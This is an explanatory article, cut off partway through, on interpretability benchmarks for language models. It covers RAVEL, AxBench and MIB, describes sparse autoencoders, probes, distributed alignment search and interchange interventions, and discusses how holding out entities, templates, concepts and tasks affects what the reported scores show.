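# Interpretability benchmarks that test methods on held-out concepts and tasks

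## What is compared, and what it means to hold something out

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers have developed many methods for finding where a language model represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", and which of its parts perform a task, such as adding two numbers. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks that compare these methods using the same data and scoring. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in text and for pushing a model to write about it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for locating the components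 and internal variables that a model uses to perform a task. All three score the methods on material that the researchers did not use to fit them.

Researchers hold something out because a finding may describe only the examples it came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons, meaning individual numbers among the 768 that the language model BERT computes for a sentence at its last layer. For each neuron, they read the sentences that gave it its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels fit neither description, so a label based on Quora alone would have been wrong. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.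 The top sentences for random directions shared a pattern 82% of the time, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random.

Researchers had already complained about thin evidence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned that unverified intuition misleads, and the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still described evaluation on tasks that were not cherry-picked as "relatively uncommon". Metrics were also a problem. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes a habit of publishing a new metric with each new algorithm, and Mueller and colleagues say they built a benchmark because of such "ad hoc evaluations". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), different families of methods still aim at different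 quantities, such as accurate reconstruction or low compute use, so their improvements are hard to compare.

### Activations, features and featurizers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Llama 2 7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Most of the methods below are applied to the residual stream.

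The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer, because in these models the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same activation at "bar" in both sentences, because the words that clarify its meaning come later.

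Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers work with a more general unit called a feature. A feature is a direction, a subspace or a dictionary entry in activation space that someone claims represents a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treats its meaning as an empirical question that needs further evidence.

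To change one feature and leave the rest alone, a researcher needs a way to split an activation into features and reassemble it, called a featurizer. Mueller and colleagues use an invertible function that maps the numbers in an activation to a new set of coordinates, and they define a feature as a chosen subset of those coordinates. The features are neurons if the function leaves the activation unchanged, or directions that involve many neurons if it is a rotation. The researcher computes the new coordinates, alters the chosen ones and applies the inverse function, and the model continues its computation from the result.

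### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the version in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with two equations, in which x stands for an activation:

Encoder: z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

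The vector z has one number per dictionary entry, and it is much longer than x. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained an SAE with 16,384 entries for activations of 4,096 numbers. The function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few entries stay active. The decoder multiplies each active entry by its own row of W_dec and adds up the results. That row is the direction in activation space that belongs to the entry. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following loss small:

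‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖z‖₀ counts the active entries and λ sets the penalty for each one. Other versions, including the one in RAVEL, use the sum of the absolute values of z's entries (the L1 norm) instead of the count.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so it is not a truly invertible featurizer. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithful the method is to the model. When Jørgensen and Hansen edit an activation, they compensate for this error by storing it (x − x̂), setting the chosen entry of z to a fixed value, decoding, and adding the stored error back.

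The loss used to train an SAE doesn't include any concepts. After training, an entry is a number that is zero on most tokens and positive on some, and somebody still has to find out what those tokens have in common. Wu and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE entries. They acknowledge that these descriptions lean towards single words and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains how SAEs scored. Huang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from z, and kept the entries to which it gave large weights. With either method, an SAE can do badly because of its dictionary or because of how its entries were labelled. A low loss doesn't show that the entries match concepts either, because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, many different dictionaries can reach a similar loss and nothing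 in the training selects the one that does.

### Probes, interventions and baselines

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from an activation. For a yes-or-no concept, the researcher fits a vector w so that sigmoid(w · h), where h is the activation, is close to 1 on texts with the concept and close to 0 on the rest. If the probe predicts the labels well, the concept can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

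Difference-in-means needs no optimisation at all. Given labelled texts of both kinds,

w = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

and the dot product of h with w serves as the detection score. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use a paired form of it. They show the model each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that displays a trait and once with the answer that does not, and average the differences between the two activations.

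An interchange intervention tests a feature by replacing its value with the one it takes on another input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher runs it on "The capital of Spain is" and stores the value of the feature that is thought to encode the country. Then she runs the Italian prompt again, overwrites the feature with the stored value and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to "Madrid", the feature encodes the country, at least for this pair. An interchange uses only values that the feature takes on real inputs. Setting activations to arbitrary numbers would be easier, but it can put the model into states that no input produces.

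Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interchange interventions to find a subspace of the activation. It starts from a random subspace, intervenes on it, and adjusts it step by step so that the model gives the expected answer more often. Training requires pairs of inputs and the answer that each swap should produce, which is more supervision than a probe receives.

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest edit replaces the activation h at one layer with h + αw, where w is a direction for the concept and α is the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work that a weak edit may have no visible effect and a strong one can spoil the text.

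Prompting achieves the same goal without changing the model's activations, for example by asking for a poem about baseball. Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request. Because prompting is so easy and requires no access to activations, a steering method that cannot beat it needs another justification, such as insight into how the model works.

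Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Results from these methods support claims of different strength, which Joshi and colleagues rank using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Probe accuracy is an association. Steering and interchange are interventions, so they support claims about what an edit did on the prompts tested. A claim about what would have happened in a particular case under an edit that nobody made ranks higher, and it needs assumptions about the model that these experiments do not supply. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues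 judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported, though that figure depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to the rungs of the ladder.

### The levels of holding out

Causal evidence from a handful of prompts may not hold beyond those prompts, just as a correlation may not. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, name prediction as one of the standards that interpretability claims must meet, and a score on withheld material tests it directly. Material counts as withheld if it was not used to fit the method, even if the language model knows it well. Huang and colleagues, for example, focus on prompts that the model answers correctly, because they want to explain its successes.

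How much a score shows depends on what the researcher holds out. Suppose she writes ten short prompts about the weather. Five are in French and name French cities ("Il pleut à Lyon"), and five are in English and name English cities ("It is raining in Leeds"). At one middle layer, she subtracts the mean activation over the English prompts from the mean over the French ones and calls the result the direction for French. A perfect score on these ten prompts would mean almost nothing, because with thousands of numbers per activation and only ten prompts, some direction will separate the two groups however she divides them.

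The mildest test uses new examples. If the direction correctly sorts "Il neige à Lyon" and "It is snowing in Leeds", which were not among the original ten sentences, it has captured more than those ten. An average over new examples can still hide many individual failures. Tan and colleagues held out half of each of their 40 datasets for testing, in the same format as the data they fitted on, and measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers. On several datasets, steering shifted the preference the wrong way for almost half of the inputs.

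New entities are names that were not used to fit the direction, such as Nantes and Hull. Success on them would rule out a direction that only stores the ten cities. The direction could still represent France rather than the French language, because Nantes is also in France and the French sentences still name French places. To separate the two, the researcher has to test sentences that mix them, such as "Il pleut à Leeds" and "It is raining in Lyon". Huang and colleagues split their data by entity in one setting and by prompt template in another, so they test generalization to new entities and to new templates separately.

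A recipe, a contract clause and a question about trains follow none of the patterns in the ten prompts. If the direction still separates French from English on new templates like these, it does not depend on talk of the weather. It could still mean "anything other than English", because French has been compared only with English. Testing it on a few paragraphs of Spanish would check this. In steering, the surrounding instructions are also part of the template. Tan and colleagues fitted vectors under one prompt and applied them under others, with added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They divided the effect by that of a vector fitted under the new prompt. The vectors often still worked, though less well on average than in the original setting, and for several concepts they were brittle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises the same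 study more harshly, citing it as evidence that steering vectors often generalise poorly to unfamiliar or slightly reworded prompts.

Testing on new concepts evaluates the researcher's recipe for finding directions, such as using ten prompts, a particular layer and difference-in-means. The direction for French cannot detect German or baseball, so she has to fit a new direction for each concept. If she fixed the recipe on French and then left it unchanged, good results on fifty other concepts show that it works beyond the concept it was developed on. If she retunes it for each concept, the results are weaker evidence of that. Wu and colleagues fit their supervised methods afresh on 144 examples per concept and choose the steering strength separately for each concept, so they hold out texts and instructions but not concepts. Tests on other concepts would provide no further evidence about whether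 the original direction represents French.

Testing on new tasks requires a method to find a different kind of thing. The language of a passage affects all of it, whereas a digit carried in an addition matters only in the middle of the computation, so a method that finds one may miss the other. The French example also includes a smaller change of task. The researcher fitted her direction to tell texts apart, and adding it may not make the model write French. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which an accurate probe gave a direction that failed to steer reliably. If the direction works for both tasks, she can detect French and make the model write it, but she still can't explain how the model chooses its language.

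A direction found in one model cannot be used directly in another, because separately trained models do not share coordinates. The researcher has to fit it again in the new model and specify which property she claims the models share. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five candidates: function, position in the network, time of emergence during training, relations to other components, and location in the space of weights. Trott examined attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that attend to the preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. The heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably more. Similarly, finding a working direction for French in a second model would support the claim that both models have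 one, but would give no reason to expect it at the same layer. Tan and colleagues, who repeated their study on a second model, chose layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

Private test labels guard against a separate problem, which is fitting to the test set. If the test set is public, a researcher can try twenty layers and thirty strengths on it and report the best pair. Organisers make this much harder when they keep the answers private and accept only a finished direction. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set alongside a public one and, for one of their tasks, fill it with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Keeping a test set private doesn't by itself make it different from the fitting data. If the French sentences in both sets are about rain in Lyon and the English ones are about rain in Leeds, even a thousand private test sentences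 can't show whether a direction represents the French language or France.

### Tasks that played no part in the invention of a method

To hold data out from a single fitted direction, researchers only need to track which examples were used to fit it. It is harder to ensure that a task didn't influence the method's design, because researchers try ideas on familiar problems and keep the ideas that work. If a method became popular because it did well on the sentiment of film reviews, a benchmark on film reviews would favour it even if every review were new.

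Mueller and colleagues note that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", so two of their four tasks, both with multiple-choice questions, are ones that interpretability researchers had largely left alone. Researchers had already studied the other two extensively: arithmetic and indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the right one of two names).

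Jørgensen and Hansen developed a method that labels SAE entries with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They tuned it on layer 32 of the model Gemma 2 9B and on seven forums, then applied it to layer 17 and to four forums they had kept out of the tuning: chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. Few studies document this separation so clearly, but it is only partial, because they used the same model and website throughout and tuned the method to improve one of the ratings that AxBench uses.

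The problem is most serious when the designers of a benchmark enter their own method. Huang and colleagues proposed a multi-task version of DAS whose training loss combines the two conditions that their score averages. Wu and colleagues proposed ReFT-r1, which jointly trains a single direction for detection and steering, the two abilities that AxBench measures. The test examples were new to both methods, but the inventors knew the tasks. Their results are good evidence of what a method can achieve when its training objective matches the test, but weaker evidence that it would outperform other methods on a benchmark designed by someone else.

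A task is also no longer new to developers once a benchmark includes it. Since 2025 they have been able to practise on the public multiple-choice data from Mueller and colleagues, so those questions may have shaped the design of a later method even if its developers never saw an item from the private set.

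## Changing one attribute of an entity: RAVEL

When a language model processes the word "Paris", it computes an activation that later helps it answer questions about the city's country, language, time zone and other attributes. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a method can find the part of this activation that holds only one of these facts.

### The dataset and its two splits

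Huang and colleagues collected entities of five types. Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
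| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

RAVEL uses attributes that depend on each other to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way around. The time zone makes the country easy to guess. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, though both are numbers of the same kind.

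Most prompts stop just before the value of an attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some are data records with an empty field, and some begin with a few solved examples. Other prompts, from Wikipedia, mention an entity without calling for any of its attributes. For the tests on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 2,800 entities and the templates on which the model was most accurate. The model answered 94% to 97% of these prompts correctly, depending on the entity type.

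The benchmark has two splits. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning settings and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. No test combines new entities with new templates, and neither split withholds attributes. A method learns a feature for "continent" from some cities or templates and has to change the continent on others, so RAVEL doesn't test whether a feature for one attribute helps to find another.

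### One swap and two scores

Suppose a method has produced a feature for "continent" at a certain layer. The test is an interchange intervention, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with Paris and Tokyo:

1. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and stores the value of the feature at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. She runs it on "Paris is in the continent of", and the model answers "Europe".
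3. She runs the Paris prompt again, but overwrites the feature at the last token of "Paris" with the stored value. The answer should now be "Asia".
4. She makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature carries the language as well as the continent.

The Tokyo prompt says nothing about continents, so "Asia" has to come from what the model computed about Tokyo.

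Two scores summarise many such swaps. For a feature that is supposed to encode attribute A:

Cause = share of swaps, on prompts that ask for A, after which the model gives the second entity's value

Iso = share of swaps, on prompts that ask for another attribute, after which the model still gives the first entity's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A continent feature with a Cause of 0.9 and an Iso (short for isolation) of 0.3 has a Disentangle score of (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. It changes the continent in nine out of ten swaps, but it also changes the other attributes in seven out of ten. A feature with a Cause of 0.3 and an Iso of 0.9 also scores 0.6, although it changes the continent in only three out of ten swaps and the other attributes in one out of ten.

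A method has to score clearly above 0.5 on this average before its score is evidence that it separated any attribute from the others. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves all the other attributes intact and almost never produces the new value. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also average 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0.

### How each method finds its feature

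Huang and colleagues applied all the methods to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The methods differ in how they choose the part to swap.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the activations so that the first coordinate captures as much of their variation as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. A linear classifier then selects the coordinates for each attribute, as it does for the SAE's entries. The selected coordinates overlapped heavily with the first ones, and for most attributes the largest selection scored best.

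The adversarial probe trains a linear classifier and a projection against each other. The classifier predicts the attribute from the activation, while the projection removes a fixed number of directions from the activation to maximize the classifier's error. The removed directions become the feature. Training requires attribute values as labels but no interventions.

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to swap, without any rotation. It gives each neuron a weight between 0 and 1 that training pushes towards 0 or 1.

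DAS learns k directions that can cut across all the neurons. If W is a matrix whose rows are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap replaces the Paris activation with

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_Paris + WᵀW h_Tokyo

where I is the identity matrix. The product WᵀW h_Tokyo keeps the part of the Tokyo activation that lies in the subspace, and (I − WᵀW) h_Paris keeps everything in the Paris activation that lies outside it. For each training pair, DAS performs the swap, lets the model finish, and computes

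L_Cause = −log p("Asia" | "Paris is in the continent of", after the swap)

This loss is small when the model gives the new answer a high probability. Training passes the error back through the frozen model and adjusts only W.

Nothing in L_Cause discourages DAS from moving the language along with the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same. For the language, this is

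L_Iso(language) = −log p("French" | "People in Paris speak", after the swap)

and the total for a city attribute is

L_MDAS = L_Cause + (1/5) × (sum of L_Iso over the five other attributes)

They extended DBM in the same way. For both DAS and MDAS, they tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096 and kept the number that did best on the development data. They report that MDAS can score well with a feature that uses about 4% of the dimensions, but 512 or 2,048 directions scored higher for most attributes. The feature for an attribute such as continent can therefore take up as much as half of the activation's dimensions.

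### Results on Llama 2 7B

The table gives the Disentangle scores of Huang and colleagues, averaged over the five entity types and multiplied by 100.

| Method | New entities | New templates | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | answers after a swap |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | answers after a swap |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | answers after a swap |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | answers after a swap |
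| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | attribute values |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | none* |
| Full replacement of the activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | none |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | none* |

*Attribute labels enter only afterwards, in the choice of coordinates or entries.

Training on interventions clearly helped, and so did letting methods use directions instead of single neurons. But most scores are close to 50, which is what an edit with no effect would get. PCA and the SAE are below 50 on both splits, and the adversarial probe and plain DBM are within about two points of it. Each score comes from a single run, so small gaps are not enough to rank the methods.

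For new cities, the SAE features had a mean Iso of 81.9 and a mean Cause of 23.7, so swapping them usually changed nothing. DAS had a Cause of 73.0 but an Iso of only 51.3. With the added loss terms, MDAS raised Iso to 89.8 but lowered Cause to 57.1, for a Disentangle score of 73.4.

MDAS failed on new verbs, with a mean Cause of 8.8 and a Disentangle score of 49.5, lower than the 51.8 of plain DAS. For example, DAS changed the past tense in 92.0% of swaps, but its Iso was 11.9, so it had more or less exchanged one verb for another. MDAS left the other attributes alone (Iso 88.4) but changed the past tense in only 1.2% of swaps. To pass both tests, the model would have to produce the past tense of one verb and the third-person form of another, and it may not store the two separately. MDAS also did poorly on the birth years of new laureates, with a Cause of 2.0.

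These failures were less severe on new templates, where Cause was 17.3 for the past tense and 12.3 for the birth year. The Context split is easier in one respect, because the method has already trained on every entity in the test. Probes on layer 7 predicted nearly every attribute perfectly for entities they had trained on. Their accuracy on new entities was 96% for the continent and 78% for the country, but 1% for the birth year and zero for the past tense. A classifier can't predict the past tense of a new verb, because almost every verb has its own answer and the right one never appeared in training. This limit doesn't apply to an interchange, which copies the value from the second verb instead of choosing from a list.

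All five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude. When DAS learned a feature for one attribute in a pair, swapping it also changed the other, and the extra loss terms of MDAS did not prevent this. Language and continent, however, could be separated. Huang and colleagues think such patterns show something about how the model organises its knowledge. The agreement between methods supports this interpretation, but all five swapped only linear parts of the activation at the same token, so the model might still separate these attributes elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

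Some entanglement may also be built into the attributes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses RAVEL's data but does not look for a separate subspace for each attribute, because attributes such as continent and country share so much information that a model would not "naturally" keep them apart. On this view, a score of 100 is not a sensible target. Huang and colleagues also say that there may be no feature with both scores at 1, which makes it hard to tell how much of a shortfall is due to the method and how much to the model.

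Separation also depended on the layer. For the country feature found by MDAS, Cause was low in the early layers because the features there did not generalize to new cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 on, while Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which had the best Disentangle score.

### Was the comparison fair?

Only MDAS and multi-task DBM were trained on both halves of the benchmark's score. The gain of MDAS over DAS, 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new templates, therefore mainly shows that training for isolation improves isolation. The improvement also carries over to withheld cities, which means that the model has a subspace where an intervention can change a city's country and leave most other facts about the city unchanged. The gain does not show that MDAS would be the best tool for a researcher who has no list of attributes to protect.

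One of the SAE's disadvantages was that Huang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, a small amount by later standards. More data may not have helped, however. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE design scored 65.7 on RAVEL with a training budget of 5 million and 64.1 with a budget of 500 million. Both budgets are far above 100,000, so the comparison doesn't settle whether more data would have helped the SAE that Huang and colleagues trained.

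Imperfect reconstruction also put the SAE at a disadvantage, though the effect seems to have been small for cities. When the SAE's longitude feature was swapped, the model still gave the right answer for the other attributes 93.3% of the time, which would not be possible if the reconstruction had erased them. The longitude itself changed in only 21.2% of swaps.

A classifier may be a poor way to choose which entries to edit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared ways of choosing entries on four pairs of models and SAEs. They used the gradient of the model's output to estimate the effect of an edit, and entries chosen by this estimate had larger effects on withheld prompts than entries chosen by correlation or probe weights. When they set single entries to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97%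 of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for a probe. Part of the SAE's low Cause score in RAVEL may therefore come from using a classifier to choose entries.

Later SAE evaluations changed this step. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL that trains a binary mask to decide which entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The dictionary is still trained without labels, but the selection is now trained using interventions, as in DBM. Scores in the later papers are typically above 60. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a mean overall score of 71.7 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.9), with a Cause of 69.8 and an Iso of 73.6. These scores aren't comparable with the 48.6 from Llama 2 7B, because the model and the selection method both changed.

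They are more useful for comparing SAEs with each other. *AdaptiveK* (2025) presents an SAE with a Cause score of about 60, roughly double that of other SAEs with similar numbers of active entries, and an Iso score of 65. A training constraint in *C²R* (2026) made SAEs less likely to spread one concept over several entries but barely changed their RAVEL scores, so reducing this spread evidently does not always make entries better for changing single facts.

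### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested how well the same selection procedure works without an SAE, which the SAE scores above do not show. Chaudhary and Geiger used four publicly released SAEs, one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. For each SAE they trained a mask to select the entries to swap, and they trained the same kind of mask on plain neurons. They used DAS, which learns its directions, to estimate the best possible score.

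GPT-2 small reliably recalls facts about few cities, and after removing names of more than one token, Chaudhary and Geiger had 40 left. They tested whether a swap could change the country and keep the continent, or the reverse. The 40 cities give 1,600 ordered pairs for each of the two attributes, and they used 70% of these for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They held out only the pairs, so cities in the test set could also appear in training, which they intended to help the SAEs.

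The table shows the Disentangle scores for changing the country.

| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Only the OpenAI SAE scored about as well as the neurons, and it didn't clearly beat them at either layer. Scores for changing the continent were similar. Since the SAE features here used a mask trained on interventions, the classifier in the original RAVEL study cannot fully explain the weakness of SAEs.

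Reconstruction error was a much bigger problem here than on Llama. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with its reconstruction and swapped nothing, the model still got 95% of the facts right with the OpenAI SAE, about half with the Bloom SAE, and 1% or less with one of the Apollo SAEs. When so few facts survive, a low Disentangle score is weak evidence about whether the dictionary has separate entries for country and continent. Reconstruction did less damage at layer 5, but the Apollo SAEs still scored only 44, so for them at least, the choice of dictionary entries matters as well as the lost information.

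The DAS result is some evidence against the objection that country and continent are too closely related to separate, since a linear subspace nearly separated the two, at least for 40 familiar cities. It also shows the limits of looking at a single token. The DAS scores fell after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city to other token positions.

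### Searching for the right token: HyperDAS

Huang and colleagues had examined only the last token of the entity's name and expected the best methods to use others as well. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the search. Their system is a hypernetwork, a second network whose output configures the intervention on the first. It receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's activations on both prompts, and proceeds as follows:

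1. It turns the description into a vector.
2. It uses the vector to score every pairing of a token in the first prompt with a token in the second, and selects the tokens to swap.
3. It computes a further vector v from the description and reflects a fixed set of orthogonal directions with the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). A reflection preserves right angles, so each description gets its own valid subspace.
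4. It swaps the activations within this subspace, as DAS does.

On Llama 3 8B, with 128 directions and a separate hypernetwork for each entity type, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. A single hypernetwork for all five types scored 80.7. The largest gain was on verbs, where Cause rose from 74.3 to 93.0 and Iso from 79.6 to 98.9. Cause also rose from 55.8 to 70.8 for cities, but barely changed for laureates and occupations. One epoch of training on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS.

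A network this flexible can get excellent results on both scores without finding a feature for any attribute. The description tells it which attribute to change, and the prompt shows which attribute the question is about, so it could learn to swap everything when the two match and nothing when they don't. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the prompt's attribute from the hypernetwork. They found another shortcut during training, when the system could blend many tokens. On occupations, three versions all scored about 94, but two of them failed once each token had to pair with exactly one other.

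Their symmetry test raises a doubt that these precautions do not remove. If a token stores a city's country, it should be the right place both to read the country and to overwrite it. For three-token city names, the best version of HyperDAS mostly read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. When Sun and colleagues trained it to treat both prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9, about level with MDAS. Nearly all of the loss came from verbs, where Cause dropped to 42.3. The case for a real improvement is strongest on cities, where the symmetric version remained well ahead of MDAS, with a Cause of 76.9 and an Iso of 90.9. A symmetric hypernetwork for all types at once still scored 54.8 with an average Cause of only 12, which again shows that a score slightly above 50 means little.

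Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, had measured a similar risk for DAS itself. Their benchmark contains 29 tasks on English grammar, nearly all adapted from the SyntaxGym test suite. One pair begins "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", and a swap along a single direction should change the next word from "is" to "are". They trained each method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others from the same templates, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap shifts the odds towards the new word. On the largest model, DAS averaged 9.95, a linear probe 3.42, difference-in-means 2.91 and a random direction 0.01. They then repeated the training with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". DAS could often produce these as well,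 although they have no grammatical connection to the sentences. Subtracting the scores on the arbitrary task left 2.48 for DAS, 3.79 for the probe and 2.85 for difference-in-means. Much of DAS's lead came from its ability to train in arbitrary answers, which testing on new sentences had not revealed. RAVEL has no comparable control. Its many possible answers make an arbitrary mapping harder to learn, but a control task would be needed to measure how much harder.

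### Where the expected answers come from

DAS, MDAS and HyperDAS all require the correct answer for each swap. RAVEL takes it from a table of facts, which is one reason to drop the entities that the model gets wrong. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces the table with the model's own answers. For a continent feature, the researcher lists the possible continents and writes a rule for what each swap should do. If the prompt asks for the continent, the swap should produce the model's answer for the second city. Otherwise, the answer should stay the same. The method then learns a subspace from random pairs of prompts, including prompts that the model answers incorrectly. It performed on par with DAS on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which reuses RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes. On science questions, it matched the model's own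 answers, including its mistakes, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers.

Another way to refine the average over swaps is to sort inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps succeed, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. In a toy example, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", and at one position DAS found a subspace for the result that passed about 78% of the swaps. The subspace worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false and the result was therefore just C, so it had captured C rather than the result of the whole formula. Li and colleagues also apply the procedure to a task based on RAVEL. The original RAVEL scores are compatible with the same kind of partial success. On new cities, MDAS changed the country in 65.6% of swaps, so the feature could be moderately reliable for all countries, or it could work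 almost always for some and almost never for the rest.

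## Finding where a model stores a task variable: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL tests whether a method can find a fact that a model has stored about an entity. Many tasks also require intermediate results, such as the digit carried in an addition, which the model must compute for each prompt. One of MIB's two tracks compares methods for locating these results. The other compares methods for finding circuits and shares the tasks, models and data splits described here.

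### Tasks, models and splits

Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): the model completes a sentence such as "When Nick and John met at the bank, Nick gave a pen to" with "John".
- Arithmetic: the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits, in six phrasings that range from a full question to a bare formula.
- Colour questions: the prompt states the colour of an object and asks for it again with four options, so the model needs no outside knowledge.
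- ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge): the model answers multiple-choice science questions from grade school, which come in an Easy and a Challenge set.

They added RAVEL's cities to the track on variables, with the country, continent and language as attributes.

The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small correctly completes 92% of the IOI sentences but correctly answers only 6% of the colour questions, so there is little point in studying how it does the colour task.

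Every example comes with fixed partner prompts, called counterfactual inputs, which supply the values for interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the partners because they largely determine what a test measures. For instance, if the partner of an IOI sentence replaced one name with a random one, the test would measure how the model chooses between the right name and a random name instead of between the two people in the sentence.

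| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
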